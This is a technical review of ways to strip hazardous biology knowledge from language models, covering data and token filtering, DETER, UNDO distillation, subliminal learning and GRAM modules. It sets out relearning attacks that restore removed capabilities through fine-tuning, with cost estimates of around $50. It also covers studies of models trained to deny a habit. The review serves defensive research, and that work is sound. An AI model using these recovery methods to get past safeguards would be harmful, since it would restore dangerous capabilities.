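In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch that differed only in what the researchers had filtered out of the training data. They wanted the models to lack the kind of biology knowledge that the WMDP questions test. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models.

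Their filter has two stages:

1. **Blocklist.** The researchers had a language model pick out technical terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology, and kept 6,178 of them. A simple program searches every training document for these terms. About 92 percent of documents pass at this stage and get no further check.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model reads the remaining documents and scores each passage for hazardous content. The researchers set the threshold very low, at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the filter removes a document on slight suspicion.

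The labelled examples for the classifier were mostly scientific papers, but the same knowledge can also appear in a lecture or an exam. The researchers therefore had a model rewrite many of the papers as lectures or exams and trained the classifier on those versions too.

The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips and added less than 1 percent to the computing needed to train a model. It added so little because the word search takes little computing and leaves the classifier only a small share of the documents to read.

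Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The last stage of training covered the final 50 billion tokens and used a mix with more science. For the strong filter, the researchers removed every document the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4 percent of documents in the main stage and 9.4 percent in the last. For the weak filter, they used the classifier in the last stage to keep harmless documents the blocklist had caught, and removed only 5 percent of documents in that stage.

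### Scores before any attack

Deep Ignorance found that WMDP's biology questions are easy to game. A program that always picks the longest answer gets 46 percent. Three other language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when they saw only the answer options, without the questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions. They also ran a second version of the test that never showed the model the options together, and compared the probability the model gave each answer on its own.

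| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |

Guessing gives 25 percent on both biology tests. The strong filter brought the model down to that level when the researchers scored answers separately, but on multiple choice the model stayed about ten points above it. Practice with the format doesn't explain the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, because when the researchers trained one of each on nearly 100,000 extra multiple-choice documents, both improved by about two points.

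The unfiltered model knew little biology, so the filters had little knowledge to remove. The researchers stopped training once that model reached 50 percent on the full public test, and it scored only 11 points above guessing when each answer was scored separately. A frontier model knows much more biology and may have learned it from many more sources than a blocklist covers.

### 305 million tokens of fine-tuning

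To attack the models, the researchers fine-tuned them on 24,453 papers on hazardous biology, the collection they had drawn the blocklist from. They trained on the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps.

The filtered models learned from the papers, but O'Brien reports in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that their performance was "still well below the no-filtering baseline" at the end. The researchers stopped at 10,000 steps, before the models had recovered.

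Deep Ignorance also tested fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that scrambles a finished model's activations on dangerous subjects. A buyer who adapts a filtered model to office work therefore seems unlikely to restore the capability by accident.

The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, and mixed the rewritten papers into the last stage of training. This gave no clear benefit, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that text that resembled biology writing helped the models guess.

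### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

A model can use information it has never learned if somebody puts it in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. When the abstract was in the prompt, both filtered and unfiltered models did well.

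Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail to answer correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstract containing the answer, no combination of defences prevented correct answers.

This is a serious weakness in an export version. A buyer with the weights can connect the model to a search engine or a folder of journal articles, and many legitimate customers will do so. The researchers reply that someone who has the document can read it without the model's help, so the model adds little. That is right about a single fact, but it is less convincing if the buyer has 200 papers and can't understand any of them, because then the model's general ability to read and combine sources would be valuable.

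The experiment doesn't show that a filtered model can do that harder job, because each answer was in one short abstract. A regulator would have to test this directly by giving the export and full versions the same documents and asking each for a long piece of work.

The same property can be useful for a hosted model, because a developer could keep the sensitive documents in a separate database and give the model access to it only for approved users.

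### Filtering single tokens

A filter that removes whole documents discards much harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep.

Their classifier labels each token using the words on both sides of it, because a word like "virus" can refer to medicine or computing. They tried two ways of using these labels. In the first, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. The second replaces them with a blank placeholder, which had a stronger effect.

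For the same damage to medical knowledge, filtering tokens cost less biology than filtering documents. To measure the damage, Rathi and Radford compared how much computing a model needs to reach the same loss, which is a measure of how badly it predicts text:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(L)}$$

Here $C$ is the computing used to train the filtered model, $L$ is its loss on medical text, and $C_0(L)$ is the computing an unfiltered model needs to reach that loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, replacing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing documents. The model trained with replaced tokens therefore predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. It scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one of the filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

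The exact size of the slowdown is uncertain. The smallest model in the study had 61 million parameters and used roughly 1/900 as much compute as the largest, by the usual rule that compute grows with the square of model size. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore seems to depend on extending the trend below the smallest model.

The slowdown also doesn't measure how much work an attacker must do to recover the capability, because an attacker who fine-tunes the model can build on everything else it has learned, including most of biology. At the same model size, the attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token replacement as after RMU, and 1.5 times as many after document removal. Token replacement therefore required about nine times as much work from the attacker as document removal, although its slowdown was more than 200 times greater.

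Token filtering also made it easier to train refusals. After the same refusal training, the model trained with replaced tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused both kinds almost equally often. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model can distinguish tokens it has trained on from ones it hasn't, and that this is easier than identifying harmful content.

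### DETER: training against the removed material

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, put the removed documents to use. They first filtered out the most medical fifth of the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of those documents. Slightly simplified, that step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta)$$

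where $\theta$ is the weights, $\ell$ is the loss on the medical documents, $\eta$ is the normal step size and $c$ sets how hard to push. Ordinary training has a minus sign in place of the plus.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed, a public database, until it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for the largest models, which have about 1 billion parameters. The two right-hand columns show how much worse each model was before the attack than the unfiltered one at predicting correct answers.

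| Method | Tokens to recover | Extra loss, medicine | Extra loss, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 4.09 | 0.59 |

An attacker needed 20 times as many tokens against DETER as against document filtering alone, and DETER harmed the model's biology performance much less than token filtering did. Its advantage grew with model size, from 3-fold at 113 million parameters to 13.5-fold at 521 million, though Glarou and Jaggi changed some settings for the largest model.

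The 2.09 million tokens amount to only 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining data, or about 335 papers if they are as long as those in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. Document filtering alone withstood about 16 papers.

Filtering fails after training on 16 papers here, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* models hadn't recovered after training twice on more than 24,000 papers. Much of the difference is probably due to what each test measured. A model can learn to predict the wording of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them. Glarou and Jaggi saw something similar. After the DETER models had caught up on predicting papers, they still did worse on medical questions than the attacked models with filtering alone.

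### Protein models without viruses

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, the way chatbots learn from text. Scientists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The models are small, and their developers usually publish the weights, often after filtering viral sequences out of the training data as a safeguard.

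In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested data filtering on models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8 percent of about 50 million sequences. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute.

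Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size, because large unfiltered models gained the most from the viral data, but it varied widely between viral families. In the 3-billion-parameter model, retroviruses, a single family, accounted for about 78 percent of the lost ability to predict viral sequences. Performance at predicting the effects of mutations fell sharply for retroviruses and barely at all for the family that includes influenza. A regulator who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the filter had worked on viruses in general.

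The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had removed. Average performance returned to the unfiltered level at every size, both for predicting sequences and for predicting the effects of mutations. Performance on other proteins got slightly worse.

A buyer might restore part of the ability without any viral data. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63 percent of its original gap on viral mutations. Ordinary Wikipedia text had no such effect in *Deep Ignorance*, presumably because it has little to do with biology. A check for accidental recovery should therefore use the kind of data the buyer plans to train on.

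### The recovery cost in dollars

Maiwald and colleagues also worked out what recovery costs. The number of arithmetic operations in a fine-tuning run is roughly

$$F = (6N + 12Lsd)\,D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. The second term covers the work of comparing tokens with one another, and depends on the model's layers $L$, its width $d$ and the length of text $s$ that it handles at once. For the 3-billion-parameter model, $F$ came to between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs. An exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ operations.

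An H100 chip can in theory perform $989 \times 10^{12}$ operations per second. Real training runs use only part of that, and the researchers assumed 34 percent. In an hour, one chip therefore performs

$$0.34 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 3{,}600 \approx 1.21 \times 10^{18}$$

operations, or 1.21 exaFLOPs. Dividing 14 and 24 by 1.21 gives about 12 and 20 hours. At $4 an hour, that costs between $47 and $79. (The lower figure comes from the operation count before rounding.) The range is wide because the researchers tested this model at only four points during fine-tuning, and recovery happened somewhere between two of them.

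The same arithmetic gives the costs for smaller models:

| Parameters | ExaFLOPs | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.2–0.4 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 3.4–3.8 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 12–20 | $47–79 |

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one *Deep Ignorance* attack costs about $50. Four attacks took roughly 17 hours on two H200 chips, so a full attack took close to 10 chip-hours, at $5 per chip-hour. The formula gives a similar figure. With 6.9 billion parameters and 305 million tokens, an attack takes 12.6 exaFLOPs, or about 10 hours on an H100.

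They describe the $50 as enough to reverse the safeguard. But if the filtered models were still well below the baseline at the end, as O'Brien reports, $50 was the cost of an attack that only partly worked. The cost of full recovery is unknown, although another few thousand steps would add only tens of dollars.

DETER's result looks even worse in these terms. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 40 seconds on one H100 and costs around four cents, although the model gains only the ability to predict medical papers.

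### Larger models and missing data

Larger models take more compute to attack for two reasons. Each token requires more computation, so the 3-billion-parameter protein model needed about four times as many operations per token as the 650-million-parameter one. Filtering also leaves a wider capability gap in a larger model, so the attacker has more to restore. Larger protein models learned more per step, but not enough to make up for the wider gap.

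The first reason is more dependable than the second. In the DETER experiments, the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell slightly as the models grew, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million. The compute needed still rose about sevenfold because each token required more compute in the larger models.

Nobody in these studies attacked a filtered model of frontier size. As a rough guide, by the formula above, fine-tuning a model that uses a trillion parameters per token on the same 305 million tokens would take about 1,500 H100 hours and cost about $6,000. If the larger model needed 100 times as many tokens, the cost would be about $600,000, which might stop a small criminal group but not a government. The attacker would also need many chips working together and engineers who can manage them.

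The dollar figures also leave out the cost of finding suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think this could become the main obstacle, and point out that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That probably overstates what an attacker would spend, since much of the money must have paid experts to write test questions, and the papers used in the attack were already public. But published papers are a less dangerous substitute for truly dangerous material, which would be harder to collect and might require an expert to judge. For viral proteins, by contrast, most of the data is free to download.

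The figures also leave out skill and failed attempts. On the other hand, Maiwald and colleagues tried only one kind of attack, and cheaper ones may exist.

Training one *Deep Ignorance* model took about 15,600 chip-hours, roughly 1,500 times as many as one attack on it. A frontier developer might avoid two complete training runs by training the filtered model first, selling that version abroad, and then continuing to train a copy on the removed material to make the full version. Rathi and Radford found that adding the material back late is reasonably efficient for a developer. They expect it to remain expensive for an attacker, but a state with a large computing cluster and the right documents could add it back in much the same way.

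### Neighbouring knowledge and hacking

Maiwald and colleagues pretrained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so some of the differences between versions could be due to chance. The main *Deep Ignorance* result is more reliable because O'Brien and colleagues trained models with four combinations of filters, and all four scored between 34 and 37 percent on hazardous multiple-choice questions, compared with 43 percent without filtering. Scores on ordinary tests are harder to interpret because LAMBADA scores varied by almost seven points among the filtered models, so a small loss in other abilities could easily go unnoticed.

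Medical customers would be most likely to notice a loss. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist includes terms such as "memory b cells", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", which appear in much ordinary medical writing. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the method removed many benign documents. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their separate tests of harmless biology because it overlaps too much with the hazardous questions. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a hospital can't use those tests to measure how much useful virology the model has lost.

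Better classifiers would help, although mistakes in the other direction also do harm. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text, but this somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. They also warn that a very large model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, in which case filtering would become less effective as models grow.

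A developer may not find out that a filter has failed until training is over, and might then have to start again. Casper and colleagues mention that the filter used for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They think filtering works best for removing a whole field of science, and less well for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can show without specialised knowledge.

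None of these four studies filtered out hacking material, so they don't show whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, and a seller can't cite them as evidence for a claim about cyberattacks. That separation would be much harder than separating virology from history, because readers can use the same report on a software flaw to fix it or to exploit it. A developer could remove ready-made exploits and malware from the training data, but removing all programming material would ruin the product.

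## UNDO: training a new model on an unlearned model's outputs

A developer who filters training data has to choose what to leave out before training starts, but many developers who want an export version will already have trained the full one. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) propose a method that starts from the full model. The developer applies ordinary unlearning to it, then trains another model, the student, to imitate the unlearned one, the teacher. They call their main version UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs).

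At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. In this kind of distillation, the student learns to match all of those probabilities by minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$. The sum is zero when they agree completely.

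A student model that starts from random weights can learn only from the teacher model's predictions. The team's LessWrong post, also called *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compares the student to a pupil whose algebra teacher pretends not to know algebra. If the teacher model's predictions about viruses are useless, the student can't learn virology from them, even if the teacher's weights still contain that knowledge.

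### Same answers, different recovery costs

Lee and colleagues tested whether making a model answer exactly like one that never saw the removed material is enough for unlearning. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second, the "oracle", on English only. They then trained two student models to match the oracle's predictions, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

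Both students' predictions nearly matched the oracle's. During later fine-tuning on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual weights learned the language much faster than the other student, which learned about as slowly as the oracle.

The researchers next replaced the oracle with models that had undergone ordinary unlearning with RMU and two other methods, and distilled each into a student that started from random weights. The students resisted relearning better than their teachers, and some resisted it nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. Results were weakest where the unlearning was poor, as with RMU on arithmetic. But each student needed as many training steps as a model trained from scratch.

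### How much damage to do

UNDO reduces this cost by starting the student from a damaged copy of the teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise of the kind developers use to initialise a new model, $\beta$ sets the size of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the teacher to replace. The student is an exact copy of the teacher at $\alpha = 0$ and a new random model at $\alpha = \beta = 1$. The developer trains the student until it recovers 95 percent of the teacher's performance on the subjects to be kept or has gone through the pretraining data once.

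A higher $\alpha$ destroys more of the hidden capability but also more of the other capabilities, so the student needs more training. Changing $\beta$ had much less effect.

| | Language | Arithmetic | Weapons-related knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 million | 300 million | 2 billion (Gemma-2-2B) |
| Kept | English | Addition, subtraction | General knowledge |
| Removed | Korean | Multiplication, division | WMDP biology or cybersecurity |
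| $\alpha$ when compared with other methods | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Distillation text, as a share of pretraining text | about 35% | about 20% | 0.015% |
| Relearning attack | 500 steps, 8 million tokens | 500 steps, 2 million tokens | Seven combinations of data and technique |

For the language and arithmetic attacks, the researchers tried ten learning rates and kept the attack's best result at every stage. Plain unlearning looked excellent before the attack, with one method cutting accuracy on multiplication and division from 87 to 1 percent while addition and subtraction fell only from 88 to 80 percent. But fine-tuning quickly undid the unlearning, as it did for two methods designed to resist relearning. UNDO resisted relearning better after both 40 and 500 steps.

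At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as filtered training and took 60 to 80 percent as many training steps. The developer had to label only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. A model this robust can still relearn the skill. According to a comment by one of the researchers under the LessWrong post, even the arithmetic model that had never seen multiplication or division reached 50 percent under this attack.

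The saving may also be smaller than it looks, because the teacher has to process all the text too. Training on a token takes roughly six operations per parameter, and producing a prediction takes two, so a teacher of the same size adds about a third to the computation per token. If the training steps are otherwise alike, 60 to 80 percent of the steps would take 80 to 107 percent of the computation of full training. Partial robustness takes less, but a critic in the same discussion pointed out that getting halfway from plain unlearning to filtering took around 30 percent of full training, which he called "brutally expensive". A developer who already planned to distil the model to make it smaller and cheaper to run would need much less extra computation.

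### The weapons-related test

The WMDP experiment most resembles an export case, but its results are weaker. UNDO slowed relearning for both biology and cybersecurity, but the student models scored about five points lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Other methods offered a similar trade-off between lost knowledge and robustness.

The researchers couldn't use the higher values of $\alpha$ on Gemma that had worked on the small models. At $\alpha = 0.25$, Gemma recovered to 49 percent on MMLU, compared with 55 percent originally. At 0.35 it reached only 37 percent, and at 0.6 it scored no better than chance. They attribute this to too little training, since they distilled on 300 million tokens and Google had trained the original on 2 trillion. Each run took about seven hours on one H200 chip, and a large developer could train for much longer. The explanation is plausible, but confirming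 it would require a larger experiment.

No larger replication of UNDO appears to have been published as of early December 2026. The nearest work is *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (Luong and Chen, 2026). Its method moves a fine-tuned model part of the way back to its weights from before fine-tuning, briefly retrains it on the material to keep, and uses the resulting changes in its predictions to guide what to forget. The resulting model stayed close to a properly retrained one, even under relearning attacks. But the method removes knowledge that a developer added by fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger found easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. A developer trying to remove virology learned in pretraining has no earlier model to move back towards.

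### What ordinary predictions can leak

A student can learn a removed fact from text that never mentions it. Suppose a company has data centres in two cities, and the developer wants to hide one location. It deletes every sentence about that city from the distillation text but keeps a harmless sentence about the other. At the point where that sentence names the city, the teacher gives a high probability to both cities, so the student learns both. This example comes from the LessWrong post's discussion, where the researchers also report a real case in which they unlearned a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees, but the student distilled from it easily relearned the skill.

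Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) isolated this effect in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*. They had a small teacher network memorise random labels, which cannot be worked out from one another. They trained a student network on 60 percent of the examples and tested it on the rest. A student that saw only the correct labels scored about 30 percent, no better than guessing among three labels, while one that saw the teacher's full probabilities scored about 50 percent. In another test, small networks built like language models recovered every held-out answer.

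The unlearning step is supposed to stop such leaks by changing the teacher's predictions everywhere. The critic on LessWrong doubted that RMU does this, because he thought it probably leaves a model's predictions on ordinary text almost unchanged. Those predictions would then leak about as much as the full version's do. One of the researchers thought that small differences on ordinary text matter, but said they hadn't tested it.

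### Subliminal learning

A student model can pick up some of its teacher's traits even when neither the text nor the obvious predictions have anything to do with them. Alex Cloud, one of the UNDO researchers, and a different group of colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe a set-up in which the experimenter instructs a teacher to love cats and has it continue lists of random numbers. After a filter removes everything but numbers, a student fine-tuned on those lists names the cat as its favourite animal more often.

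In Cloud's experiments this worked when both models came from the same base model and failed when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student a Qwen model. A simplified calculation shows why shared weights help. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount $\Delta$, and $J$ describes how the outputs on some text change with the weights. The outputs then differ by about $J\Delta$. One training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, and

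$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the text is about, so the student may acquire any trait stored in $\Delta$.

A dangerous skill could transfer to an export version in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that skills can transfer this way. They fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, the teacher, to count letters, which raised its accuracy from 27 to 95 percent. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, and the copy reached 60 percent. They also taught a teacher an arbitrary mathematical function that no model could have seen before. A student trained on this teacher's probabilities learned part of the function, but training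 on the text alone transferred only the answer format.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) comes closer to the case of a teacher that conceals something. It used 14 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a habit it had been trained to deny. When asked directly, the teachers admitted the habit 22 percent of the time on average. Students built on the same Llama model and trained on the teachers' ordinary chat answers admitted it 65 percent of the time at their peak. The students evidently picked up the habit more readily than the denial, which is the opposite of what the algebra analogy predicts. In a separate run, removing every answer that displayed the habit made no significant difference. The admission rate rose much less in a smaller Llama student with a different base.

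Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on. That would be reassuring, because UNDO trains all the weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo observed transfer even when they trained all the weights of a small model (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026).

Tang and colleagues also found that animal preferences can pass between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. When students trained on number lists, transfer was usually much weaker between different models. Among students that outperformed every control, the typical gain was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and under 1 point when they differed in both starting weights and data order. When students trained on the teacher's full probabilities,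 as in UNDO, matching models had no consistent advantage. But much of that transfer came from the probabilities of the animals' names, which good unlearning should suppress. Random starting weights therefore reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

### Is a damaged copy different enough?

In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee, the UNDO paper's lead author, uses subliminal learning to explain why distillation works. He argues that hidden traits don't pass to a freshly initialized student. This supports distilling into random weights, but UNDO's student starts partly from the teacher's weights. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each of its starting weights is 0.4 times the teacher's weight plus 0.06 times random noise.

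In the WMDP experiment, $\beta$ was zero, so the student began with the teacher's weights multiplied by 0.75, with no noise added. Training could in principle restore the teacher, including its hidden knowledge, by multiplying every weight by 4/3. The calculation above suggests that imitation could pull the student back towards the weights that contain the knowledge, but it doesn't prove that this happens, because it holds only for small differences between the models.

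Lee and colleagues' own attacks are the best evidence that a student needn't inherit much hidden capability. A student that had inherited much hidden ability in Korean or multiplication would have relearned it faster than a model trained on filtered data, and at the strongest settings the students didn't. The WMDP results can't show how much knowledge the students inherited, because there was no version of Gemma trained on filtered data to compare them with. Lee thinks enough damage is necessary but not sufficient, and expects the amount needed to depend on the model and the capability.

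More noise isn't necessarily safer. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added the same noise to both teacher and student, and the transfer of animal preferences became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. UNDO adds noise only to the student, so this isn't a direct test of it, but the result suggests that transfer depends on how much the two models differ, not on how noisy they are.

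### What to ask the seller

A seller who says a model was distilled may have started from random weights and used a well-unlearned teacher, or done neither. A checker should examine the teacher first. If the teacher was the full model and the seller only kept dangerous questions out of the distillation text, the student may still have learned the answers to them from harmless questions. If the teacher was an unlearned model, the checker needs to test it too, including the probabilities it gives to correct answers it no longer writes.

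The seller should hand over the prompts and explain whether the student learned from full probabilities or only from written answers. Full probabilities can carry more hidden information, but the letter-counting result shows that using only written answers doesn't guarantee safety. Reading the data can reveal obvious mistakes, such as answers that contain the removed material, but it can't rule out hidden information, since number lists look harmless to any reader.

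The starting weights matter most, so the seller should say whether they were random, a damaged copy of the teacher (with the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$), or an existing model. The last case is easy to overlook. A company might distil into a smaller model that it or somebody else had already trained on unfiltered data, and that student could have the dangerous knowledge before distillation began. A checker with both models' weights could look for similarities between them, but a dishonest seller could disguise these by reordering parts of the network. Saved copies of the student from the start and middle of training would be better evidence.

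The checker should also ask about any training done after distillation. Developers often distil a model and then train it to follow instructions. If the seller used the full version to write examples for that training, the training may have restored some of what unlearning removed.

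## GRAM: building removable capabilities into one training run

A developer who uses data filtering or UNDO to make a second version of a model has to repeat much of the training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to get both versions from one training run. The method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), gathers what the model learns about a sensitive subject into a separate set of weights, called a module. The developer would keep the module in the full version and delete it from the export version.

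AE Studio, a technology company, developed GRAM in collaboration with Anthropic, and the research is still early. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not applied GRAM to any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

### Choosing which weights learn from which text

Ordinary training computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Any text can change any weight, so knowledge about viruses ends up spread through the whole model file.

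Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced an alternative in *Gradient Routing*. The developer decides in advance which weights may learn from which text. In its simplest form, the training step becomes

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(x)\, \frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

where $\theta_j$ is one weight, $\ell(x)$ is the loss on text $x$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The mask $m_j(x)$ is 1 if that weight may learn from the text and 0 if it may not. A masked weight can still help with the prediction.

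In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues restricted what a model learned from the word "California" to a single number in its activations. After training, that number was also closely linked to Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not restricted learning from those words. They call this effect absorption. Once one part of a network handles a subject, it reduces the errors on related text, which leaves less for the other weights to learn.

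They also tried to remove virology from a model with 700 million parameters by routing 20 words such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the chosen region hurt the model's predictions of ordinary web text more than its predictions of virology papers, so they had to repair the model with a little more training. GRAM is designed partly to address this problem.

### The core and its modules

Each layer of a standard language model contains a block called an MLP, which holds a large share of the weights. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a small block beside it for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

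$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_1$ is the core block, $E_i$ is the block for subject $i$, and $m_i$ is a switch set to 0 or 1. A module consists of one subject's blocks in all the layers. Ablating a module means setting its switch to 0. The layer then adds nothing from that module, so the developer can delete its weights from the file.

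The training rules depend on the text:

- **General text:** The core always runs and learns. Some of the time, one randomly chosen module runs and learns too, so that the core works well with or without modules.
- **Text on a sensitive subject:** The core and that subject's module both run, and the module always learns. The core and the other shared weights learn only with probability $p_{\text{as}}$.

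In the main experiment, $p_{\text{as}}$ was 0.5, so the shared weights were frozen only about half the time the model was learning from virology text, although Anthropic's summary describes them as frozen during this training. Roland and colleagues also sampled virology text three times as often as its share of the data. Together, these settings imply that the shared weights learned from about one and a half passes through the virology papers. A GRAM model without its virology module has therefore still trained on virology, even if it performs like a model that never did.

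### Reading a compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. For a model $M$ and a subject $D$,

$$\mathrm{CR}(M, D) = \frac{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M, D)\big)}{L_D^{-1}\big(\ell(M_0, D)\big)}$$

Here $M_0$ is an ordinary model trained on all the data, $\ell(M, D)$ is the loss of model $M$ on subject $D$, and $L_D^{-1}$ converts a loss into the training step at which $M_0$ reached it.

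Suppose the ordinary model trains for 20,000 steps and ends with a virology loss of 2.50, while a GRAM model without its virology module has a virology loss of 2.63. If the ordinary model reached 2.63 at step 12,000, the compute ratio is 12,000/20,000, or 0.6.

A ratio of 1 means that the reduced model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary one. At a ratio of 0.6, the loss in this invented example is only about 5 percent higher, because models improve slowly late in training. Rathi and Radford's slowdown is essentially the inverse of this ratio. Their 30-fold slowdown from removing medical documents corresponds to a compute ratio of about 0.03, whereas ratios for removed subjects in GRAM's smaller experiments were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8.

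Data filtering did no better in the same experiments, so GRAM isn't the cause. The removed text was a small part of the training data, and training on the general text gave the models much of what they needed to predict it.

### Five versions from one run

The first experiment used 2 million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. The researchers gave four topics their own modules in a model with 26 million parameters. This produced five profiles, one with no modules and four with one module each. For comparison, they trained five separate models on filtered data. They also tested MaxEnt, which unlearns a topic after training, and LoRA, a common way to add a small set of trainable weights to a finished model. For LoRA, they trained the base model on general text only, froze it, and trained one add-on per topic.

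| Method | General stories | Kept topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering. In one sample, a boy wakes to a strange whirring noise outside his home. With the module for alien encounters, the model continued the story with a small alien in the yard. Without the module, it had the boy find tiny robots working in the fields.

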